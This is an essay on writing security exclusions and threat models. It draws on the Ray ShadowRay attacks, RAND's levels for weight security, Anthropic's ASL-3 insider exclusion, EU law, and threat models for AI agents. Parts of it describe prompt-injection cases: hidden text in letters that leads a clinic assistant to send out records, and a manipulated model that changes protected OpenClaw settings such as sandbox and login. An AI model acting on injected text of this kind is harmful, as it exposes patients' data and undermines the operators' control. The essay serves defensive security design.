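| Report | Adversary | Can already do by design | Gains from the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed web address runs code | Anyone who can reach the dashboard | Run any code | Nothing |
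| Missing login (CVE-2023-48022) | Anyone who can reach the dashboard | Run any code | Nothing |
| Web page sends commands to Ray on a visitor's laptop (CVE-2025-62593) | Anyone who can get a developer to open a web page | Nothing | Running any code |

Without a stated boundary, nobody could fill in the third column, and every report would turn into an argument about what the product was supposed to do. The catalogue's entry for the missing login records such an argument. CIRCL's copy of it, *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023), lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and notes that Anyscale considers the report irrelevant. The two judgments differ because the score is based on an attacker who can reach Ray over the network without an account, while Anyscale assumes that the network keeps such people away.

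The test has a weakness because it takes the boundary as given. A vendor can pass it by drawing the boundary so widely that every likely attacker is already inside. The test could not show whether Anyscale had put the boundary in a sensible place, but attacks were already providing evidence about that.

### The attacks of 2023 to 2025

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, reported that intruders had been taking over Ray clusters through the missing login for at least seven months. It called the campaign ShadowRay. The intruders mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the clusters also held database passwords, AI models, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo researcher Avi Lumelsky said the team had seen hundreds of compromised clusters in three weeks, according to Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability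 is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)*.

Counts from that period vary widely. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 affected hosts worldwide. The difference may be mostly due to the units counted. Lumelsky said each cluster had one public address and usually contained hundreds or thousands of servers, so a scan of public addresses would count a whole cluster as one host.

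Anyscale called the clusters misconfigured and released a tool that checks for open network ports. Its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) warned that a clean result did not guarantee safety, since a firewall might redirect traffic in ways the tool could not detect. A spokesperson told Help Net Security that Ray was not vulnerable if users kept its default settings or followed its documentation. Oligo disagreed, reporting that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, encouraged people to open the dashboard on every network connection. If so, some users exposed their clusters by following one page of the instructions without reading another.

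The second campaign was larger. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who broke into clusters, used them to find and attack others, and limited the mining to about 60% of each machine's processors so that owners would not notice. One compromised server had access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets.

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. This is the most widely repeated number in their report, and it is easy to mistake for the number of victims. They confirmed that only "a portion" were vulnerable or compromised, without saying how large the portion was, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes the 230,000 as servers that were scanned, which is closer to the original than calling them compromised.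 The growth since 2024 is also uncertain. The report's main text gives the 2024 number as a few thousand, but a chart caption describes a tenfold increase, which would make the 2024 number around 20,000.

### Whether anybody reads exclusions

Ray's users had a written warning, but many seem to have missed it. Oligo's researchers found that industry experts they spoke to did not know the dashboard accepted jobs. This case can be used to argue that stating exclusions is useless.

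The scans exaggerate the failure, though, because they only find servers that people left open. They miss teams that read the warning and put their clusters behind a firewall. Nobody knows how many teams did this, or what share of Ray's users followed the advice.

Even a widely read warning leaves many people exposed when a product is popular. Suppose 100,000 teams install a program that is safe only behind a firewall, and 95% of them follow the documentation. The other 5,000 are open to anyone who scans the internet, and scanning takes the same effort however few vulnerable teams there are.

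The dispute also kept the warning from reaching people through scanning software, which many companies rely on to check their programs against the CVE catalogue. The catalogue's operator uses the "disputed" tag without deciding which side is right, but Oligo found that many scanners skipped disputed entries. Google's database of open-source flaws did not list this one at first. A security team could therefore scan its programs regularly without learning that Ray needed a firewall.

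Ray has since moved the warning to where users are more likely to see it. According to Ray's documentation on authentication, the command that starts a cluster's main machine now prints a warning if the cluster has no authentication. A developer may ignore the warning, but at least sees it when starting the cluster.

### Whether exclusions excuse bad products

Anyscale had a serious argument against adding a login. It feared that users would trust the login too much and neglect network security, leaving them less secure than before. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ", and in November 2023 it promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer. Oligo, despite having reason to be critical, praised Anyscale's security team for responding quickly and cooperating fully. It also reported Anyscale's explanation that authentication was complex to add and might break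 existing programs.

Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced the promised feature for Anyscale two years later, on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, and described it as filling "a missing layer". With the feature on, a cluster accepts only requests that include a secret token. The announcement called it "opt-out", which would normally mean on by default. But VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled By Default Insecure Configuration* found that version 2.52.0, released on 26 November, left authentication off unless the user enabled it. According to Ray's documentation, authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61.

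The risk of false confidence is a weak justification for the delay. Anyscale's own hosted service had authentication throughout, so the company evidently thought it useful there. The company now addresses the risk by telling users in its documentation that tokens supplement a controlled network and cannot replace one, which it could have done in 2023.

The second flaw undermines the original position further. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that Ray tried to stop web pages from sending it commands by rejecting any request labelled as coming from a browser. In Firefox and Safari, a page could change that label. A malicious page or advertisement that did this, and also got round another browser protection, could run commands on the laptop of a developer using Ray. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of flaws under active attack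 on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

Anyscale accepted this one as a vulnerability and had fixed it in version 2.52.0. That was right by the test above, because the author of a web page was never supposed to be inside Ray's boundary. But some of the developers at risk had done nothing the documentation warned against. They ran Ray on their own machines, away from the public internet, and their browsers carried the attack across the boundary. A token would have stopped the attack, because the page could not read or guess it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) records a related flaw, published in February 2026, that let a web page delete jobs or shut down part of Ray. It also affected version 2.53.0 if the dashboard was reachable and the user had not turned on authentication.

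An exclusion leaves a threat to another party, so it is reasonable only to the extent that they can handle it. A cloud company can reasonably take responsibility for a firewall, but a data scientist with a laptop can hardly do so for every web page she opens. If the vendor could easily close the gap and the customer could not, the vendor should close it, even if the documentation assigns the job to the customer. The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is likewise much more reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre than for one that belongs to the attacker.

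It was still useful for Anyscale to state the limit. Otherwise, Google and Red Hat would have had less information to act on, and critics would have found it harder to show that the boundary was in the wrong place.

### What attackers learn

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Engineers now apply this rule to security systems in general. It is the classic answer to the worry that publishing a system's limits helps attackers. For example, a clinic that publishes "We do not defend against a malicious administrator" may seem to be telling criminals whom to bribe.

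Kerckhoffs's principle does not by itself justify publishing the limits, because it concerns systems that remain secure after disclosure, while an exclusion describes a place with no protection. A better argument is that attackers gain very little from the disclosure. Professional attackers already know that root access defeats a program's own checks and that administrators can read what they administer. Someone who finds an open Ray dashboard can send it one request to find out whether it needs a login. Customers need to be told because they will never send that request.

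The Ray case fits this but does not prove it. Oligo's oldest record of an intruder opening a remote connection from a Ray cluster dates from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the flaw appeared in the CVE catalogue, so the attackers did not need the catalogue entry. Attackers did use more specific material later. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the 2025 group got in with demonstration attack code that others had published.

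Working attack code and the address of a server with a known, unrepaired flaw both save an attacker effort, so the clinic should keep such details private until it has fixed the problem. It can safely publish the general statement that its administrators can read the records, because no repair is coming that would change this.

### How AI developers name their attackers

The weights of a large model are valuable, and some companies that train such models now state which thieves they expect to stop. Much of the vocabulary they use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest type of attacker that a system at that level can probably keep out.

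| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
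| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each row also implies which attackers a company does not claim to stop. A company that claims level 3 is admitting that a leading intelligence agency could probably take its weights. That is far more informative than "industry-leading security", and it lets readers compare companies that use the scale. However, the budgets are rough, and no company can test itself against a billion-dollar operation.

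Anthropic included its own list of attackers in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which uses a different scale from RAND's, covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and many insiders. Early in 2025 the standard excluded highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened that exclusion to every insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

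Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. If most technical staff could request the access, the standard no longer gave much assurance about insiders. Anthropic had presented the change as minor. Its announcement of the ASL-3 measures also included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how much data could leave its systems, and both would hinder an employee trying to steal the weights.

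Greenblatt's point about numbers is the stronger one. Anthropic called the excluded group "sophisticated" insiders but defined them by their access, so an engineer with no skill at theft would count. People with that access are also the best placed to steal weights. Linwei Ding, for example, took Google's chip designs using access he had through his job as an engineer. The controls Anthropic described may work well against such a person, but the company had stopped promising that they would.

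The episode is still a good argument for writing exclusions down. Both versions of the policy named the insiders they excluded, so a critic could compare the two within days and see exactly what had changed. If Anthropic had promised only "strong protection for model weights", it could have made the same change without revising the text.

### Duties in European law

The European Union has begun to ask for such statements. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers of the most capable models to set a security goal that names the attackers their measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since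 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The code does not list state agencies among the attackers every developer must address. A company that did not expect an attack from one could leave them out of the goal, although it might have to defend that judgement to the Commission.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products, including most software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to tell users what a product is for, what security environment the manufacturer provides and what security properties the product has. They will also have to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant security risks, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. Exposing a program built for a private network to the internet seems to be a clear example. The Act came into force in December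 2024, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

If the clinic were in the EU, it would probably have no duties under either document, because it runs its assistant for its own staff and sells nothing. Its contractor might well have some. If the contractor sells the gateway to other clinics as a product after December 2027, it will have to tell them in writing that the gateway depends on a properly configured server. The Act largely exempts software that people give away outside any commercial activity, so the contractor will still have to work out for itself the limits of the 300 open-source packages inside the gateway.

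## How to write an exclusion

The European rules require some developers to describe the limits of their products but don't prescribe the wording. Two older standards specify in more detail what such a description must contain.

### Assumptions that somebody has to meet

The Common Criteria (2022) are an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of products. The developer first writes a security target, a document that sets out what the evaluators will hold the product to. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), it contains three lists:

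- threats that the product or its surroundings must counter
- organisational security policies, which are rules that the product's owner has to follow
- assumptions about the place where the product will run

The developer then writes objectives to address the lists. Some are for the product, and the rest are for its operational environment, meaning the machines, networks and people around it. The product can counter a threat, but it can't make an assumption true, so every assumption needs an objective for the environment. Part of a security target for the clinic's gateway might look like this.

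| Entry | Type | Objective | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a letter makes the model send out a record | Threat | Block every transfer that no clinician has approved | The gateway |
| The clinic keeps conversations for only 30 days | Policy | Delete older conversations automatically | The gateway |
| The model can reach the network only through the gateway (A1) | Assumption | Set file permissions and network rules to match | The administrators |
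| The administrators follow the rules (A3) | Assumption | Vet the administrators and divide their powers | The clinic's manager |

The standard requires only the split between product and environment, so naming a person in the last column is more than it requires. The split alone is enough to show when the contractor and the clinic have each left the firewall to the other. In that case, "A firewall protects the server" would be an assumption with no objective next to it, and an evaluator should send the document back.

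The standard also restricts what a developer may assume. Buyers can publish a protection profile, a template of requirements for one type of product. A developer who claims strict conformance to a profile may not add an assumption that covers a threat the profile requires the product to counter. If a group of clinics published a profile requiring AI medical assistants to withstand hidden instructions in letters, a vendor could not conform by assuming that letters contain none. A developer may drop an assumption if the product itself does what was assumed.

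Stating an assumption does not make it true. The standard's official corrections note that evaluators typically assume administrators follow the security target's policies "at all times", although the level of trust assumed varies between documents. A certified product may therefore give a clinic no protection from its own administrators, but the clinic can learn this from the security target.

### Attacks that an author has to mention

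The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical protocols in numbered documents called RFCs, and each must have a section on security. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, also known as RFC 3552, set rules for these sections because earlier ones had been "relatively weak". Authors must sort attacks into three groups:

- attacks that are out of scope "(and why!)"
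- attacks that are in scope and that the protocol is open to
- attacks that are in scope and that the protocol protects against

The middle group, which is easy to forget, covers weaknesses that the designers accept as their problem but have not solved. Without it, they would be tempted to call every unsolved problem out of scope. Authors must also consider a minimum list of attacks, including eavesdropping, replaying old messages and altering messages in transit, and must identify possible denial-of-service attacks. A reader can check the section against the list to see what is missing. For an AI application, a similar minimum list might include a hostile host, operator, dependency and network observer.

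Several of the other rules would improve most security pages for AI software. Authors whose protocol runs over a secure layer such as TLS must specify which protections they expect from that layer and what the combination achieves. They must also discuss use on the open internet with no firewall, even if only to justify excluding it, because people often move protocols built for closed networks onto the internet later, as Ray's users did. They should also describe the risk that remains after all the defences are in place.

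Rescorla and Korver illustrate the right tone with a sample statement about Unix passwords. They explain how an attacker can obtain a password and add that pauses between login attempts help only "to the extent that attackers are impatient".

RFC 3552 excludes compromised end-systems, the computers at either end of a connection, because protecting against them is "extraordinarily difficult". But it says that when breaking into a single machine would cause widespread damage, as with a certificate authority, authors should consider the security of that machine, including physical attacks. The same reasoning applies to the attestation keys in server chips, since an attacker with one stolen key can deceive customers who have never used the chip it came from. By that standard, chip makers have not sufficiently justified excluding physical attacks.

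### Four documents for AI software

The four projects compared here protect different things, but each has published a statement of what it does not defend.

OpenClaw is an assistant that people message through chat apps and that can run commands on its owner's computer. Its *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. grith's *Threat model*, the formal version, lists eight adversaries for its monitoring software. Apache Magpie (2026) is a set of skills and tools that helps maintainers of open-source projects handle security reports and releases from their own workstations. Bodea and colleagues state the limits of Omega, which runs agents inside a trusted execution environment.

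| Document | Main exclusions | Reason given | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Hostile users who share a gateway | Everyone who can message an agent shares its powers | Run a separate gateway for each group, ideally on separate machines |
| grith | Attackers with the user's account, root or a kernel exploit | Only for the user's account: the boundary is "the kernel's job" | Nothing specific |
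| Apache Magpie | A malicious operator or model provider; physical access to the workstation or a compromised account on it | The provider has its own threat model, and the workstation is its owner's concern | Approve each provider under a contract on where data is kept; keep the sandbox and confirmation prompts on |
| Bodea and colleagues | Physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks | None in the statement itself | Choose a data centre with good physical security |

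OpenClaw's statement is the easiest to act on. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read every conversation on its gateway, including other users'. If the clinic ran OpenClaw for all its staff, a receptionist might be able to find out from the agent what a doctor had discussed with it. The trust model names the settings that narrow this access and recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust one another. It also lists common misreadings, such as mistaking a session key (a label that routes messages) for a login.

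Grith's entry for root gives only the attacker's capability ("root"), the goal ("anything") and the words "out of scope". That is accurate, but a reader doesn't learn what would be lost or what to do next. Missy's *Threat Model*, written for another self-hosted agent, explains that someone with root can read the program's memory, modify the program or take the key to its store of secrets. However, this explanation is under the heading "Physical Access", where a reader worried about an administrator might not look.

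The two documents also use "compromised dependencies" to mean different things. Grith lists them as a threat it defends against, meaning packages that the agent runs. Missy excludes them, meaning the packages inside Missy itself. The shared phrase can mislead readers into thinking grith is stronger, but grith's list has no adversary who controls grith's own packages.

Magpie's document is by far the most thorough. It gives the conditions and the symptom of a violation for each of its 36 claims, and the file or decision behind nearly all of them. Its 17 disclaimers have a column for "false friends", features that a user could mistake for protection. For example, one tool checks the sandbox settings that Magpie ships but does not protect an operator who loosens them afterwards. The document is long, though, and a maintainer with ten minutes would probably learn more from OpenClaw's page.

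### What a named boundary decides

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* explains which reported flaws the company will fix. Microsoft intends to issue a fix or guidance if a flaw violates the purpose of a security boundary or feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, Microsoft normally leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows and may never address it.

Microsoft's document names ten security boundaries, including the one between ordinary programs and the kernel. It also lists things that people wrongly take for boundaries, and one entry reads "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary". Microsoft explains that administrators are part of the trusted computing base because they can disable security features and uninstall updates, so a barrier between them and the kernel would achieve little. The exclusion applies only to the main Windows kernel, not to the Secure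 Kernel, a separate component that guards secrets.

Microsoft has used this wording to decide real cases. Dark Reading reports that when the security company Fortra described a way to gain full control of a Windows machine, Microsoft pointed to the administrator-to-kernel entry and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Google Project Zero describes the same effect with User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft first presented it as a strong barrier, then downgraded it to a feature and no longer made fixing bypasses a priority. When a Project Zero researcher reported flaws in its intended replacement, Administrator Protection, Microsoft fixed all of them.

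Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, objects that Microsoft says the line between administrator and kernel is not a security boundary, yet defends it with driver signing, Secure Boot and a list of blocked drivers. Microsoft's position is consistent if those measures only slow an attacker down, but Landau is right that outsiders can't easily tell which bypasses Microsoft will fix.

A March 2026 advisory covered the ability of OpenClaw plugins to run commands on the host. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) records that plugins run inside OpenClaw's own process and count as trusted code, so the advisory only clarified the trust boundary.

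The next two concerned a tool, available only in the owner's sessions, that lets the agent change the gateway's settings. A guard was supposed to stop the model from changing settings reserved for the operator. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), published in April, reports that the guard missed several of them, including those for sandbox policy, login and TLS. A model under prompt injection could change these permanently. OpenClaw extended the guard and rated the flaw medium because it did not let a stranger take over the gateway remotely.

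The repair was incomplete. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published in May, explains that the guard relied on a hand-maintained list of forbidden settings, which was missing newer ones. OpenClaw replaced that list with a short list of permitted settings and rejected changes to any others. This time it rated the flaw high severity, because the model "is not a trusted principal" under its security model.

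| Report | Who acts | Position under OpenClaw's trust model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin runs commands on the host | A plugin the operator installed | Trusted | Clarification |
| Agent changes protected settings (April) | A manipulated model | Not trusted | Defect, medium |
| Agent changes protected settings (May) | A manipulated model | Not trusted | Defect, high |

OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit the settings as a trusted operator, so a model that edits them gains a great deal of authority, while a plugin that runs commands gains none it did not already have. The boundary determined whether each report described a defect, but not how severe the defect was, since two flaws in the same guard received different ratings.

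Every such document also needs a rule for cases its writers did not foresee. Microsoft treats a component as a boundary only if the company has named it as one, so an unlisted case is decided against the person who reports it. If a report fits no rule, Magpie's maintainers pass it to a person to decide, and they may not dismiss a report based on a guess. Magpie's rule is safer for users but takes more of the maintainers' time.

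### The parts of a useful exclusion

An exclusion needs eight pieces of information if a reader is to act on it.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What the adversary can do | Readers imagine somebody weaker or stronger |
| Which assumption fails | Nobody can tell which claims to stop relying on |
| Which properties are lost | Readers underestimate the harm |
| What still holds | Readers give up on protection they still have |
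| Who is responsible | Each party leaves the job to another |
| What else can reduce the risk | Readers know the danger but not what to do |
| How somebody might notice | The failure continues for months |
| When the statement will be reviewed | The exclusion outlives its reason |

The review date matters because systems and attackers change. RFC 3552 ruled some threats out of scope in 2003, as Arkko and Farrell pointed out when they later drafted additions to it. Microsoft dates every revision of its criteria and notes what changed, so a reader can see that the administrator-to-kernel entry is from January 2019. A scheduled review may come too late, so Magpie's maintainers also revise their model when they ship a new kind of component or receive a report they cannot classify with it.

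### The clinic's claim, rewritten

Suppose the clinic's website states that "all data is encrypted and a human approves every action." Both claims are false, because the gateway decrypts every question for the model and the assistant looks up records without human approval. The statement also doesn't specify which adversary these measures are meant to stop.

To make the example definite, suppose the clinic has adopted some of the cheaper defences. An outside firm runs a separate firewall that lets the server connect to nothing outside the building except the hospital. The hospital stores a fingerprint of the log every night and accepts at most 20 referrals a day. Administrators copy in software updates from another computer. The gateway runs under a restricted account, and replies still stream to the screen word by word. The clinic could then publish this:

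> Our assistant sends no patient record outside the clinic unless a clinician has approved that transfer. This protects against anyone who has no account on our server, even if they can send it network traffic or put text in front of the assistant, for instance in an emailed letter. It depends on the server and its software working as intended, on our administrators following our rules, and on the clinician seeing the true recipient and reading the request. The assistant looks up records, drafts letters and books appointments without approval. We encrypt the access keys on the server's disk and the traffic between the server and staff computers. We do not protect against the following.
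>
> 1\. **Someone who takes control of the server.** An intruder with root access can change the operating system, so we can no longer assume that it enforces our rules. The intruder could read every record and conversation on the server, send records without approval and falsify new log entries, but could not send data from the server directly to anyone but the hospital without also breaking into the firewall. We erase conversations after 30 days, so the intruder could not read older ones. Our contractor must install security updates within a week. A confidential machine would reduce this risk, but we do not use one. The hospital will tell us if it receives a referral that our log does not show. We review this exclusion every January and after any break-in.
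>
> 2\. **A dishonest administrator.** Three people administer the server, and each can do everything described above without breaking in. We assume they follow our rules, but nothing on the server forces them to. Any of them could read any conversation, remove the approval step or keep an action out of the log. They could not change log entries more than a day old without leaving a mismatch with the hospital's copy, and they do not control the firewall. Our manager is responsible for choosing administrators. Requiring two people for each change would reduce the risk, but we have not yet done this. Our privacy officer compares the log with the hospital's records every month. We review this exclusion every January and whenever an administrator joins or leaves.
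>
> 3\. **Hostile code in software that other people wrote.** The assistant loads about 300 outside packages. We assume none is hostile, but we have not read them. A hostile package could read the records and keys that the assistant uses, and skip the approval step. It would not have root access unless it exploited a further flaw, and the firewall would still apply. Our contractor is responsible for the list of packages, fixes the version of each one and waits three days before installing a new version. This would not stop hostile code that stays hidden for longer. The firewall firm tells us about unexpected connections it blocks. We review this exclusion every three months.
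>
> 4\. **Someone watching our network.** Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. We assume nobody has attached a listening device to our network. Someone who has may be able to guess what subject staff are asking about, but cannot read or alter the messages, and the approval step still works. Our administrators are responsible for checking the network for unknown devices every month. Sending each reply whole and padding it to a fixed size would reduce the risk, and our contractor will add this by March. We would probably not notice the watching, because it leaves no trace on the server. We review this exclusion when the change is in place, and every January.

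This is about 600 words long and most patients will not read it, so the clinic also needs a short version that keeps the exclusion that matters most to them: "The assistant sends your record outside the clinic only if a clinician approves. Our administrators can read what staff ask it, and we rely on them not to misuse this." The second sentence is uncomfortable to publish, but without it the first would suggest more privacy than patients have.

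### Tests for a bad exclusion

An exclusion can contain all eight parts and still be unreasonable. The worst kind excludes the adversary that the product is sold to protect against. One example in Microsoft's criteria is Shielded Virtual Machines, a feature intended to help protect a virtual machine against "malicious fabric admins", the people who run the host. Microsoft does not plan to fix bypasses of the feature by default, because it depends on administrators being unable to compromise the kernel, and the criteria do not treat the separation between administrator and kernel as a security boundary. A customer who bought the feature for this protection has no commitment from Microsoft to fix a bypass by a host administrator. Omega has a milder form of the problem, because it is meant to resist a malicious cloud operator but not the physical attacks that the operator's staff could carry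 out. Readers can check any product for this problem by crossing the excluded adversaries off the advertised list and seeing who is left.

Default settings can also undermine an exclusion. OpenClaw advises users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage it could do. Yet in its standard single-operator setup, the agent can run any command on the host without asking, which OpenClaw calls "intentional UX". Its maintainers also dismiss reports of prompt injection unless the injection bypasses a policy, login or sandbox. Under these defaults, an injected command would apparently bypass none of them, because there is no approval rule to break. The trust model page states all this, and a careful person may well prefer the convenience, but a user who never reads the page takes on the risk without choosing to.

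Magpie's maintainers handled a similar conflict better. They had temporarily switched off the rule that enforces a second person's review of every code change. So they kept unreviewed changes in their threat model and weakened their claim about releases, rather than excluding the threat on the grounds that everything is reviewed.

Some exclusions depend on a condition that users cannot meet. Missy's document advises people to run only tool servers they trust, but users of postmark-mcp had good reason to trust it for its first 15 versions. Users can pin a version, which Missy recommends for its own packages. The clinic should likewise check whether its clinicians can read every request, as it promises they do. If reading a request properly takes 20 seconds and a clinician receives 90 a day, she needs half an hour. If she does not have that time, the assumption is false, and the clinic should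 reduce the number of requests instead of blaming her for skimming.

An exclusion may also be too far from the claim it limits. The Omega paper claims in its abstract that the system "fully secures agent state", but lists the excluded attacks only at the end of its threat model section. Researchers know to look there, but a buyer who reads the abstract quoted in a brochure does not. A vendor therefore has to put the limit on the same page as the claim.

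A project with a record of past bugs can also test its exclusions against them, as Magpie's maintainers did. Before publishing, they checked about 40 old issues, code changes and scanner alerts against a draft of the model without looking at how the project had dealt with them. Three of the draft's statements would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had fixed. One disclaimer was meant to cover a weak way of limiting which skill may call a tool, but its wording also covered tampering with the tool's policy file. They narrowed all three statements, and a later review found two more that were too broad. After the changes, the model excluded none of the fixed problems. This result is weak evidence about future reports, because they had adjusted the wording to fit those same cases, but the five mistakes were real and took little effort to find.
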